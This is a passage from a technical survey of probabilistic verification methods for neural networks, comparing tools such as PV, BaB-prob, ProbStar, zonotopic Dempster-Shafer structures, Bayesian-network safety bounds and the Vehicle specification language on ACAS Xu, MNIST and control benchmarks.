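The connection to counting is easy to see, because a ReLU network can evaluate a logical formula. Suppose that the formula has n true-or-false variables, and give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each. Two ReLUs can round an input x to a bit:

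max(0, K(x − ½)) − max(0, K(x − ½) − 1)

This expression is 0 below ½ and 1 above ½ + 1/K. A few more ReLUs compute "and", "or" and "not". With uniform inputs, each of the 2ⁿ combinations of bits is equally likely, so the probability that the network outputs "true" is the share of combinations that satisfy the formula. The narrow input ranges in which the expression is between 0 and 1 add an error of at most n/K. If K exceeds n·2ⁿ⁺¹, this error is small enough that multiplying the probability by 2ⁿ and rounding gives the exact number of solutions. An algorithm that could compute such probabilities quickly for every network could therefore quickly count the solutions of every formula.

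The result concerns exact probabilities. An approximate answer is much easier to get if a statistical certificate is acceptable, because the number of samples needed for a given margin of error does not depend on the number of inputs.

### Certainty against confidence

Some earlier methods for counting unsafe inputs give probabilistic guarantees instead of certain ones. Meel, Saxena and colleagues (2019) proposed a framework that estimates how many inputs satisfy a property and guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the estimate is close to the true count. ε-ProVe, a later tool by Marzari and colleagues, splits the input region as PV does but uses random samples to decide whether each part is safe, so its upper bound on the violation probability also holds with a chosen confidence. ProVe_SLR, also by Marzari and colleagues, computes the exact probability by splitting until no part is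 undecided.

Boetius and colleagues compared PV with both on an ACAS Xu property about a distant and much slower aircraft. An input violates the property if "clear of conflict", the first of the five outputs, gets the highest score. In these networks, the highest score marks the least preferred manoeuvre. Inputs are drawn uniformly from the relevant region.

| Network | Exact value (ProVe_SLR) | PV, 10 seconds | PV, 1 minute | PV, 1 hour | ε-ProVe, 99.9% confidence |
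|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | at most 3.61% (65 s) |
| 4,9 | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0 to 3.31% | 0 to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | at most 0.73% (20 s) |
| 5,8 | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | at most 4.52% (57 s) |

On two of the three networks, PV's upper bound after ten seconds was lower than ε-ProVe's after about a minute, and PV's bound is certain to hold. In a larger comparison of 36 cases, PV's bound was both tighter and faster to compute in 13, and looser or slower in the other 23.

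ε-ProVe is not the strongest rival if the only goal is to estimate the probability, because it also produces a list of regions that are probably safe. Plain sampling is far more efficient at that single task. For network 4,3, about 15,000 random inputs would give a 99.9% confidence interval as narrow as PV's interval after an hour. A network of this size can process that many inputs in well under a second. The extra time buys certainty, not precision.

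Certainty is most useful when violations are very rare or impossible. Suppose the toy network is unsafe only when y2 exceeds 4.6. Sampling alone could not prove that the probability of an unsafe output is zero, but PV proves it after examining three boxes, because y2 is at most 1.5 when a is negative and at most 4.5 otherwise.

Marzari has since combined sampling with bound propagation in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*. The method estimates the ranges of the hidden neurons from samples and uses these ranges to tighten the linear bounds. A verifier then needs less computation, but its proofs hold only with a chosen probability.

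### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Some analytical methods avoid boxes. PROVEN (Weng et al., 2019) computes linear bounds in a single pass and calculates the probabilities from them. If g always lies between two linear functions of the input, the probability that g is positive lies between the probabilities that each function is positive. When the inputs are normally distributed, a linear function of them is too, so each probability takes one evaluation of the normal cumulative distribution function, even with thousands of inputs.

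On the toy network, the upper line is y2 ≤ a + 3. It exceeds 3 only if a > 0, which has probability 1/2. With CROWN's usual slopes, the lower line is y2 ≥ 0, which never exceeds 3, so the bounds on the probability are 0 and 1/2. PROVEN cannot narrow these bounds because it never splits anything.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) adds splitting but applies it to neurons. It picks a neuron whose input may have either sign and creates one branch where that input is negative and another where it is not. The neuron's ReLU is linear in each branch, so the linear bounds become tighter. BaB-prob then bounds the joint probability of each branch and the event, adds up these bounds, and next splits the branch with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds.

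For the toy network, two splits are enough:

| Split | Branches | Bounds on P(y2 > 3) |
|---|---|---|
| none | all inputs | 0 to 1/2 |
| first neuron | a − b ≥ 0; a − b < 0 | 0 to 1/4 |
| second neuron, within the first branch | a + b ≥ 0; a + b < 0 | 1/8 to 1/8 |

After the first split, the branch a − b < 0 needs no further work, since y2 cannot exceed 3 there. In the branch where both sums are at least zero, y2 equals 2a exactly.

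Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound and complete for ReLU networks. A network has finitely many neurons, and once a branch fixes the sign of every neuron, the linear bounds are exact. In the worst case, n undecided neurons produce 2ⁿ branches, so the growth is exponential in the number of neurons rather than inputs. In practice, BaB-prob can often stop long before it reaches that many branches.

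The proof assumes that the probability of a branch can be computed, which is difficult because a branch has slanted sides. Its probability is the chance that many linear inequalities hold at once, and this has no simple formula for normally distributed inputs. Boetius and colleagues mention the same difficulty as an obstacle to splitting neurons in PV. Wang and Tsiotras estimated these probabilities by sampling, so their experiments produced statistical certificates, with confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems.

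They tested two ways of choosing the next neuron to split. The first goes through the layers in order, so all earlier layers are already linear and the boundary between the two new branches is exact. The second scores each neuron by how much splitting it should improve the bound on the output, and skips neurons whose branch boundary is too uncertain.

Most of the tests added slight normal noise to an input and asked whether the network keeps its answer with a probability of at least 95%. Each problem had a limit of 120 seconds on a computer with a graphics processor. The table gives the share of problems that each method solved:

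| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, in order | BaB-prob, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| MNIST, 2 convolutions, 32 channels | 784 | 23% | 0% | 53% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutions, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |

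PV was better on the two benchmarks at the top, which have few inputs, and BaB-prob was better on images. But BaB-prob was also better on some problems with few inputs. On safenlp, a benchmark of classifiers with 30 inputs, PV solved 42% of the problems and both versions of BaB-prob solved over 99%. On a set of control tasks with two to five inputs, PV solved 92% and BaB-prob solved all of them.

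PV's average times on the image networks show why it fails there. On the smaller MNIST network, for example, it solved a third of the problems and averaged 80.02 seconds per problem. The two-thirds that reached the 120-second limit contribute 80 seconds to that average, so the solved problems took a few hundredths of a second each. PV solved a problem only when its first bounds were conclusive, and splitting pixels for two minutes solved no others.

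These problems are also local, since each concerns only small amounts of noise added to one image. Covering images in general would require a distribution over them, such as the one PROLIP takes from a generator.

### Letting samples choose the cuts

PV always cuts a bounded range in the middle, which may be far from the boundary. The toy example makes this rule look better than it is, because repeated halving reaches the boundary at a = 1.5. If the unsafe threshold were 2.9, the boundary would be at a = 1.45, and PV would keep halving the box around it without ever cutting exactly there.

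*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to place the cuts. Its "probabilistic hulls" are boxes aligned with the axes of a normal distribution, which makes their probabilities easy to compute. Like PV, the method takes the most probable undecided box first. It runs the network on random points in the box and checks which outputs are safe. If some are safe and others unsafe, it samples again and tends to keep the points whose outputs lie closest to the limit.

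From these points it builds a regression tree, which predicts how far the output is from the limit using a series of tests that each compare one input with a fixed value. Because each test uses a single input, the leaves of the tree are boxes, and their sides tend to follow the boundary. With the toy threshold of 2.9, the tree would have several cuts near a = 1.45, and only a thin box between them would remain undecided.

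CROWN then decides each leaf. The samples are used only to choose where to cut, so a misleading sample can slow the analysis but cannot make the bounds wrong. FairSquare uses step functions in a similar way.

Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs. They compared their method with ProbStar, which tracks sets of inputs through a ReLU network exactly but discards improbable ones, and with a basic version of branch and bound that always halves the longest side.

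| Network | Hulls: probability of a safe output | Time | ProbStar: probability of a safe output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.985 to 1.000 | 47 s | 0.934 to 0.997 | 316 s |
| 2-9 | 0.954 to 1.000 | 249 s | 0.880 to 1.000 | 747 s |
| 3-7 | 0.924 to 1.000 | 386 s | 0.912 to 0.998 | 465 s |
| 5-3 | 0.973 to 1.000 | 81 s | 0.954 to 1.000 | 145 s |

On all nine networks, the hulls gave a narrower interval in less time. Only the lower bound improved, since ProbStar's upper bound was equal or slightly tighter every time. The lower bound matters more for safety, because subtracting it from 1 gives the largest possible violation probability. For network 1-6, the hulls reduce that figure from 6.6% to 1.5%.

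Basic branch and bound failed to finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. PV might still have finished, because its preferred rule for choosing which input to cut works better than halving the longest side. The stopping rule was also demanding, requiring every undecided box to have a probability below 0.00001. In a second experiment, on networks with tanh activations that ProbStar cannot handle, basic branch and bound produced bounds within a 30-minute limit. The hulls gave tighter bounds on all nine networks. On network 3-1, they took 68 seconds, compared with 1,413 for basic branch and bound.

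The results are not directly comparable with PV's own ACAS Xu figures because the input distributions differ, and Li and colleagues describe the unsafe case as the first output being the lowest, not the highest. They also chose their settings by trying 250 combinations on network 1-6, one of the nine networks in the comparison.

Their largest problem by number of inputs was a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five layers of 20 neurons. The specification requires the controller to correct a tilt. The hulls again beat ProbStar on all four combinations of network and property, and took 13 to 34 seconds with parallel computation. But the bounds were much wider than for ACAS Xu, leaving between 8% and 65% of the probability undecided. Li and colleagues had stopped splitting boxes at a probability of 0.001, a hundred times higher than for ACAS Xu, and they acknowledge that the number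 of boxes still grows exponentially.

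## Bounds when the input distribution or the weights are uncertain

The bounds from branch and bound hold for one exact input distribution, which a designer rarely knows. On the toy network, the probability that y2 ≥ 2 is 1/4 if a is uniform on [−2, 2]. If a instead follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.66, and b stays within [−1, 1], the probability is about 6.5%. A verifier can soundly bound either probability, but a bound computed for one distribution may be false for the other.

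### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, uses a lower and an upper cumulative distribution function to represent partial knowledge of a distribution. It contains every distribution whose cumulative distribution function lies between the two.

Suppose the designer knows only that a is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 0.5 and 0.66. The probability that a is below 1 is 97.7% with the smaller standard deviation and 93.5% with the larger one. Since y2 ≥ 2 exactly when a ≥ 1, the probability that y2 ≥ 2 is between 2.3% and 6.5%. If the designer knows only that a lies in [−2, 2], the p-box is much wider, and this probability could be anything from 0 to 1. When a p-box's lower and upper cumulative distribution functions coincide, it is an ordinary distribution.

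### Dempster-Shafer structures

Computing with pairs of curves is awkward, so most methods replace a p-box with a Dempster-Shafer structure. This is a finite list of intervals, each with a mass, and the masses add up to 1. A mass of 0.2 on [1, 2] means that a probability of 0.2 lies somewhere in that interval, with no information about where. Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, a seminar talk, give this example:

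| Interval | Mass |
|---|---|
| [−1, 0.25] | 0.1 |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.2 |
| [0.25, 1] | 0.3 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.1 |
| [0.5, 2] | 0.1 |
| [1, 2] | 0.2 |

Two of the intervals lie entirely below 0.6, so the probability of a value up to 0.6 is at least 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Every interval except [1, 2] lies at least partly below 0.6, so this probability is at most 0.8. GuBPI adds up its interval traces by the same rule, but here the intervals may overlap.

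To convert a p-box into N intervals, a program divides the cumulative probability into N equal steps and assigns each interval a probability of 1/N. Each interval starts where the upper function reaches the bottom of its step and ends where the lower function reaches the top. For the normal distribution with an uncertain standard deviation, cut off at 2, the last two of four intervals are [0, 0.45] and [0.34, 2]. They overlap because the top quarter of the distribution can start as low as 0.34 or as high as 0.45, depending on the standard deviation.

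### Passing the masses through a network

Goubault and Putot describe how to run a ReLU network on these structures. Adding two independent variables means adding each interval of one to each interval of the other and multiplying the two intervals' masses. ReLU changes each interval by the usual interval rule and leaves its mass unchanged.

With two intervals per input, a has mass 1/2 on each of [−2, 0] and [0, 2], and b has mass 1/2 on each of [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. Then u1 = a − b has mass 1/4 on each of [−2, 1], [−3, 0], [0, 3] and [−1, 2]. The number of intervals multiplies with every addition, so the program merges some of them. Merging the first two and the last two gives [−3, 1] and [−1, 3], each with mass 1/2, and ReLU maps these to [0, 1] and [0, 3].

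The next addition, y2 = h1 + h2, is harder because h1 and h2 both depend on a and b. The structures record the distribution of each neuron but not how the two vary together, so a sound rule has to allow every possible dependence. Using more intervals cannot close the resulting gap between the bounds. With 1,000 intervals per input, the bounds on P(y2 ≥ 2) are still 0.062 and 0.502.

These figures are close to the best provable from the separate distributions of h1 and h2. The sum is at least 2 whenever h2 is, which has probability 1/16, the lower limit. The sum can reach 2 only if h1 or h2 is at least 1. Each of these events has probability 1/4, so the upper limit is 1/2.

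### One zonotope for each combination of intervals

Zonotopes lose less precision because their shared noise variables record some of the dependence between quantities. In one of two approaches that Goubault and Putot tried, a single *probabilistic zonotope* covers the whole input region, and each input's noise variable has its own Dempster-Shafer structure. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds a new noise variable with an unknown distribution. Using more intervals in the input structures does not reduce this uncertainty.

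A *zonotopic Dempster-Shafer structure* starts with one zonotope for every combination of input intervals. Each zonotope's mass is the product of the intervals' masses and stays the same through to the output. For the combination with a in [0, 2] and b in [0, 1], the sum a + b cannot be negative, so the second ReLU is exact. The difference a − b lies in [−1, 2], and the method encloses its ReLU between the lines ⅔(a − b) and ⅔(a − b) + ⅔. The resulting range for y2, [0, 4.33], is inconclusive. For both combinations in which a is negative, y2 is at most 1. The violation probability is therefore at most 1/2, a bound that requires only four zonotopes.

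Goubault and colleagues list the bounds on P(y2 ≥ 2) for uniform, independent inputs:

| Intervals per input | Interval structures | Probabilistic zonotopes | Zonotopic structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.05 to 0.52 | 0 to 0.76 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 to 0.502 | 0 to 0.751 | 0.25 to 0.251 |

Only the zonotopic structures converge to the true value. The last row took them 3 seconds, although it involves a million zonotopes.

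The same experiment suggests that rounding can affect the bounds. The event y1 ≤ −2 has probability zero, but the boxes next to the edge b = 1 with a ≥ 1 reach −2 at their boundary, so a strict upper bound has to include them. With 100 intervals per input, there are at least 25 such boxes out of 10,000, so the bound should be at least 0.0025, but the published value is 0.0014. Rounding probably moved the computed outputs of some boxes just above −2, which left those boxes out of the bound. The published bound still holds here because the true probability is zero.

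### Aircraft and rocket benchmarks

Goubault and Putot compared zonotopic structures with ProbStar on the ACAS Xu networks. They cut the five inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, which gives 600,000 zonotopes per network. The table shows bounds on the probability that "clear of conflict" gets the highest score, for four of the nine networks:

| Network | Zonotopic structures | Time | ProbStar, approximate | Time | ProbStar, exact sets | Time |
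|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0 to 2.0% | 46 s | 0.0003% to 5.3% | 207 s | 0.002% | 1,424 s |
| 2-2 | 0.4% to 8.1% | 48 s | 2.0% to 9.4% | 299 s | 3.5% | 2,103 s |
| 3-7 | 0.006% to 13.6% | 44 s | 0.2% to 7.5% | 331 s | 0.4% | 2,598 s |
| 5-3 | 0 to 3.9% | 40 s | 0 to 3.3% | 140 s | below 0.001% | 419 s |

The zonotopic structures gave a lower upper bound than ProbStar on five of the nine networks, but ProbStar gave a higher lower bound on all nine. The ProbStar times come from its own paper, which used a somewhat faster computer, so the actual difference in speed is larger. On four rocket-landing problems, the zonotopic structures took 69 to 84 seconds and proved upper bounds of 0.06% to 3.4% on the probability of a violation. ProbStar took 449 to 2,216 seconds, and its upper bounds were 1.6% to 10.5%.

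ProbStar tracks sets soundly but estimates their probabilities numerically. When Goubault and Putot repeated its exact analysis of network 1-6, they got 0.0016% with eight processor cores and 0.0007% with four, compared with the published 0.0019%. These differences hardly matter in practice, but they show that the "exact" column contains estimates.

Goubault and Putot chose the number of intervals for each input by hand. They also tried a simple loop that starts with one interval per input and refines the inputs that matter most. On network 1-6, this loop took 112 seconds to prove an upper bound of 2.8%. The number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

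These benchmarks use exactly specified normal distributions, so they measure speed and precision but do not test the main advantage of p-boxes. The bounds can also be loose. On network 3-7, the proven upper bound is 13.6%, while the estimate is 0.4%.

Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) address this looseness in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*. They cover the input p-boxes with samples and run the network on those samples instead of on sets. They prove that a dense enough covering represents the output uncertainty accurately, and derive error bounds. On ACAS Xu, their method works as a standalone verifier and as a partial check on how much the set-based bounds overestimate the uncertainty.

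### When the dependence between inputs is unknown

Zonotopic structures require independent inputs, and that assumption can be as questionable as the choice of distribution. The toy network's second hidden neuron is at least 2 when a + b ≥ 2, which has probability 1/16 if the inputs are independent and uniform. The probability falls to 0 if a is large only when b is negative, and can reach 1/4 if large values of a and b occur together.

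A *copula* describes dependence separately from the individual distributions. It is a function C that combines the cumulative probabilities of the inputs into their joint cumulative probability:

P(a ≤ s and b ≤ t) = C(P(a ≤ s), P(b ≤ t))

The copula C(p, q) equals pq when the inputs are independent, and the smaller of p and q when they always rise together. An *imprecise copula* gives lower and upper limits on C, as a p-box bounds a single distribution.

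The copula C determines the probability of each combination of intervals. For example, the probability that a and b are both in their upper halves is 1 − ½ − ½ + C(½, ½) = C(½, ½). This probability is 1/4 if the inputs are independent, and between 0 and 1/2 if the designer knows nothing about their dependence. If the designer knows only that C(p, q) is at least pq, meaning that the inputs tend to rise together, it is between 1/4 and 1/2.

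Goubault and colleagues first used an exact copula and carried it through each layer together with the intervals. This recovers the information about h1 and h2 that plain interval structures lose. With 1,000 intervals per input, the bounds on P(y2 ≥ 2) narrow from [0.062, 0.502] to [0.248, 0.252]. They also applied the method to networks with up to eight layers that advise a train whether to brake, once with exactly known uniform inputs and once with imprecisely known normal ones. They acknowledge that the wrapping effect worsens with depth and that the method needs more computation than zonotopes.

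*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, June 2026) also makes the dependence between inputs imprecise. Each interval now has a lower and an upper limit on its mass, and an imprecise copula joins the inputs. The lower bound on the mass of a combination of intervals uses the lower copula for added terms and the upper copula for subtracted terms. The upper bound does the reverse. The final bounds on the violation probability hold for every distribution and dependence compatible with the stated limits.

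ReLU sends all negative numbers to zero, which leaves the copula undefined over part of its range. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues handle this by merging every interval that starts at or below zero. In the toy network with two intervals per input, all four intervals for a − b start at or below zero, so they merge into [0, 3] and the analysis loses all information about that neuron. Finer intervals reduce the loss but require more computation, which already grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer. The number of intervals also grows exponentially with each affine step. The paper presents only the theory and leaves an implementation to future work.

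### Probabilistic abstract interpretation without bounds

Abstract interpretation runs a program on simplified descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. Interval bounds are the simplest example. Probabilistic abstract interpretation does the same with probability distributions, but a simplified distribution gives a sound bound only if it accounts for everything it leaves out. Dempster-Shafer structures meet this condition by assigning probability mass to intervals without specifying where in each interval the mass lies.

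*Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) proposes two approximate descriptions of the input distribution. One fits a smooth curve to the input probabilities, such as a sum of three bell curves, and transforms that curve at each layer. The other groups the inputs into clusters and runs the network only on the centre of each cluster. Neither bounds the approximation error, so the results are estimates rather than sound bounds.

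Clustering can miss possible outputs. With uniform inputs and two clusters, the toy network's cluster centres are at a = −1 and a = 1, both with b = 0. The outputs y2 at these centres are 0 and 2, so the clusters give a probability of 0 that y2 exceeds 3, when the true probability is 1/8. The method that transforms curves is also limited, because it uses the inverse of each layer and ReLU has no inverse. Zhang and Wiklicky illustrate both ideas with small affine examples and leave real networks to future work.

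### Random weights

In a Bayesian neural network, the weights are uncertain too, because training produces a posterior distribution over them instead of one number for each. The spread of the predictions shows how uncertain they are. A probabilistic program would draw the weights of such a network with sample statements.

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, ask how likely it is that a network drawn from the posterior is safe for every input in a region:

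P_safe = P( f_w(x) is in S for every x in T )

Here T is the input region, S is the set of safe outputs, and only the weights w are random. The inputs have no distribution, so the guarantee covers an attacker who can choose any input in T but not the weights.

A version of the toy network with one random weight shows how a verifier can bound this probability. Let y = w(h1 + h2), where w follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and require that y never exceed 5. The largest possible value of h1 + h2 is 4, so the network is safe whenever w ≤ 1.25, which has probability 0.994. Interval bounds show only that the sum is at most 6, which proves safety for w ≤ 0.83, with probability 0.05. Linear bounds show that the sum is at most 5, which proves safety for w ≤ 1, with probability 0.5. Both results are valid lower bounds on the true probability of 0.994, but they fall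 well below it because the bounds on the sum are loose.

### Adding up safe boxes of weights

With thousands of weights, Wicker and colleagues search for safe boxes of weights as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by allowing each weight to move up or down by a margin proportional to its variance.
3. Pass the input region and the weight box through the network together, using interval or linear bounds.
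4. Keep the box if every possible output is safe.
5. After many draws, merge overlapping boxes to avoid counting any weights twice, and add up the boxes' posterior probabilities.

The third step needs a new rule because both factors in a product can now vary. The smallest and largest products of two intervals occur at their endpoints. For a weight in [0.9, 1.1] and a neuron in [−1, 2], the four endpoint products are −0.9, −1.1, 1.8 and 2.2, so the result is [−1.1, 2.2].

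If the posterior treats the weights as independent normal variables, the probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight, so that

P_safe ≥ Σ over boxes Π over weights ( F(u) − F(l) )

This is FairSquare's sum over boxes, but F, l and u now refer to a weight instead of a person's attribute. The random draws only determine which boxes to check, so an unlucky draw cannot invalidate the bound. Other kinds of posterior require sampling to estimate the probability of each box, so the final figure is also an estimate.

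The researchers tested the method on a collision-avoidance network with four inputs, 512 hidden neurons and nine possible instructions to the pilot:

| Property | Interval bounds: P_safe at least | Time | Linear bounds: P_safe at least | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always advises descent in the chosen region | 0.974 | 136 s | 0.980 | 723 s |
| always advises climbing in the chosen region | 0.970 | 117 s | 0.987 | 628 s |
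| never advises descent in the chosen region | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 139 s |
| never advises climbing in the chosen region | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 148 s |

On MNIST, they certified that a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons had P_safe above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images. With 512 neurons per layer, the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. But each pixel in these two-layer tests could change by only 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about a quarter of the step between neighbouring grey levels, so the region contains no other image that a standard file could store. In tests with one hidden layer, each pixel could change by 0.025, or about six grey levels.

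### The limit set by the number of weights

Larger networks are difficult because the probability of a box is a product over all the weights. The MNIST network with two layers of 512 neurons has about 670,000 weights and biases. A box that extends two standard deviations on each side of every mean contains 95% of each weight's distribution, but the whole box has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁵⁰⁰. To contain 90% of the posterior, a single box must extend about 5.2 standard deviations on each side.

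Using many boxes hardly helps. Even if 10,000 boxes never overlapped, they would need an average probability of 0.00009 to reach the same total, so each would have to extend about 4.3 standard deviations per side. The method can therefore certify a high probability only if the network stays safe under every combination of weight changes up to that size. This requires a narrow posterior or a very small input region. PROLIP's latent boxes have vanishing probabilities for the same reason, even though they have only 100 dimensions.

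In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) extended the method to upper bounds and to the decision the network makes after averaging over its posterior. They divide the weight space into boxes, bound the output for each, and average the bounds, weighting each by its box's probability. Deployed Bayesian networks normally use the averaged prediction rather than the prediction from a single draw of the weights.

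Their largest example is a convolutional network with 471,000 parameters that distinguishes speed limits from warning signs. For one speed-limit sign, they proved that the network gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.81 even if every colour value changes by up to 2/255. For a meaningless sign, they proved that neither class reaches 0.75, so the network remains uncertain under all the allowed changes. These results required adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small input changes.

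### Reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles

Errors in a controller's model of the world can accumulate over many decisions. In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) use a Bayesian neural network to predict a vehicle's next state from its current state and the controller's action. They compute a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle reaches a goal within a given number of steps without hitting an obstacle.

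The algorithm divides the states into small cells and works backward from the goal, whose cells get the value 1. For any other cell, it chooses a threshold v and searches for boxes of weights under which every state in the cell moves to a cell with a value of at least v. The cell's new value is v multiplied by the total probability of these boxes and by a factor for random noise. With the published settings, the noise factor for a vehicle with two position and two velocity variables is 0.99⁴, so each step reduces the bound by at least 3.9%.

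The same calculation can improve the controller by selecting, for each cell, the action with the best estimated value. The table compares these synthesised controllers with ones that ordinary reinforcement learning had produced, on three obstacle courses:

| Course | Controller | Simulated runs that succeed | Average certified probability | States with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | learned | 79% | 0.21 | 64% |
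| One obstacle | synthesised | 94% | 0.79 | 81% |
| Three obstacles | learned | 81% | 0.19 | 48% |
| Three obstacles | synthesised | 94% | 0.60 | 62% |
| Zigzag | learned | 82% | 0.19 | 19% |
| Zigzag | synthesised | 100% | 0.71 | 91% |

The bounds for the learned controllers are low mostly because the method could not prove higher ones, since about 80% of the simulated runs succeeded. The model had a single hidden layer of 50 neurons, but certifying 50 time steps took six hours on 90 logical processor cores. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With layers of 12 neurons, the average bound fell from 0.81 for one layer to 0.62 for three, although drawing more weight samples raised the three-layer bound to 0.87 and took 1.5 times as long.

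The guarantee from Wicker and colleagues also assumes that the weights are redrawn at every time step, so errors in opposite directions can partly cancel. It doesn't cover the case where one fixed but unknown set of weights describes the vehicle. The same error could then recur at every step and push the vehicle steadily off course.

The certificate also applies only to the posterior that training produced. For the learned controller on the one-obstacle course, the average bound was 0.21 with a posterior from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.40 with one from variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the weights. Variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty, and here its estimate was five to ten times smaller. An overconfident model can therefore get a better certificate than a more cautious one.

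## Checking bounds during training: Vehicle and interval bound propagation

GuBPI, PV and the other tools above analyse a network after training. Ordinary training only reduces errors on examples and does not use the specification, so the proof may fail, and the designer then has to retrain the network and try the proof again. Researchers have brought specifications into training either by translating them into part of the loss or by training the network on the bounds a verifier would compute.

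### A car controller specified once

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) describes a language of the same name. Its compiler turns one specification into a training loss, a set of queries for a verifier, and a file for a theorem prover (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof). Without such a compiler, a designer has to write the specification three times and judge informally whether the versions agree.

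Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a crosswind. At each time step, a small neural network reads the current and the previous sensor measurement of the car's sideways position and changes its sideways velocity. The wind speed shifts by at most 1 per step, and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The car must never leave the road. In Vehicle, the requirement on the network looks roughly like this:

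```
@network
controller : Tensor Rat [2] -> Tensor Rat [1]

normalise x  = foreach i . (x ! i + 4) / 8
safeInput x  = forall i . -3.25 <= x ! i <= 3.25
safeOutput x = let y = controller (normalise x) ! 0 in
               -1.25 < y + 2 * (x ! 0) - (x ! 1) < 1.25

@property
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

Here `x ! 0` is the current reading and `x ! 1` the previous one, both in metres from the centre of the road. The types include the size of each tensor, so the compiler can reject a specification whose dimensions don't match.

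The limit of 1.25 follows from the physics. If the car was at p and is now at c, with no change in velocity or wind it would next be at 2c − p. The controller adds y and the wind adds at most 1. Sensor errors can shift the estimate of 2c − p by at most 0.75, so the next position is less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 metres from the centre, which keeps the car on the road. Daggitt and colleagues prove by induction, in the theorem prover Agda, that any controller that respects this limit keeps the car on the road forever. The proof uses only ranges for the wind and sensor error, not probabilities, although they call the environment stochastic.

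For the verifier, Vehicle rewrites the property in terms of the numbers that the network actually receives. The `normalise` function maps a reading of −3.25 metres to 0.09375 and one of 3.25 metres to 0.90625. After this substitution, one of the two queries is:

```
0.09375 <= x0 <= 0.90625
0.09375 <= x1 <= 0.90625
16 x0 - 8 x1 + y0 <= 2.75
```

One query describes inputs for which the sum is −1.25 or less, and the other describes inputs for which it is 1.25 or more. The specification holds if the verifier, Marabou, finds no solution to either. It is hard to tell from these numbers that the queries are about a car, so Daggitt and colleagues want people to write and review the version in metres. They call the missing link between the two versions the *embedding gap*.

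The third output lets Agda combine the result about the network with the proof about the car. The file declares the network without its weights, since the largest network verified purely inside a theorem prover had only a few hundred neurons. Agda calls Vehicle to check whether the property holds, and Vehicle looks up Marabou's stored result. Vehicle also compares a fingerprint of the network file with the one it recorded, so retraining the network invalidates the proof. Agda has to accept the result without verifying it, because Vehicle does not yet produce a certificate that Agda could check.

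Vehicle can verify only what Marabou can. It rejects non-linear constraints and specifications that mix "for every" with "there exists", and it treats the network's numbers as real numbers. The example is also very easy, as its authors acknowledge. The one-line controller y = p − 2c makes the sum exactly zero.

### Why a low specification loss is not a proof

To produce a training loss, Vehicle uses *differentiable logic*, which replaces true and false with a number that measures how badly an input violates the property. In DL2, one of the five logics it offers, the requirement a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b) and "and" becomes addition. For the car this gives

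loss = max(0, |y + 2c − p| − 1.25)

With c = 2 and p = 1, a controller output of −1 gives a sum of 2 and a loss of 0.75. An output of −3 gives a sum of 0 and no loss. The training algorithm uses the gradient of the loss to determine which way to change the weights.

The specification covers every pair of readings, but training evaluates the loss only at samples. Suppose the controller violates the property in a square 6.5 centimetres on a side, which is one ten-thousandth of the input region. Then 10,000 random samples would all miss the square with probability 37%. Even if some samples land there, the average loss can still be small, so the violations can go unnoticed. Daggitt and colleagues state that training does not guarantee that the specification holds, and that guaranteeing it through training remains an open problem.

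An Agda proof shows that Vehicle's loss and verifier queries express the same property. This rules out a translation error between the two, but it doesn't show that training has succeeded, so Marabou still has to check the finished network.

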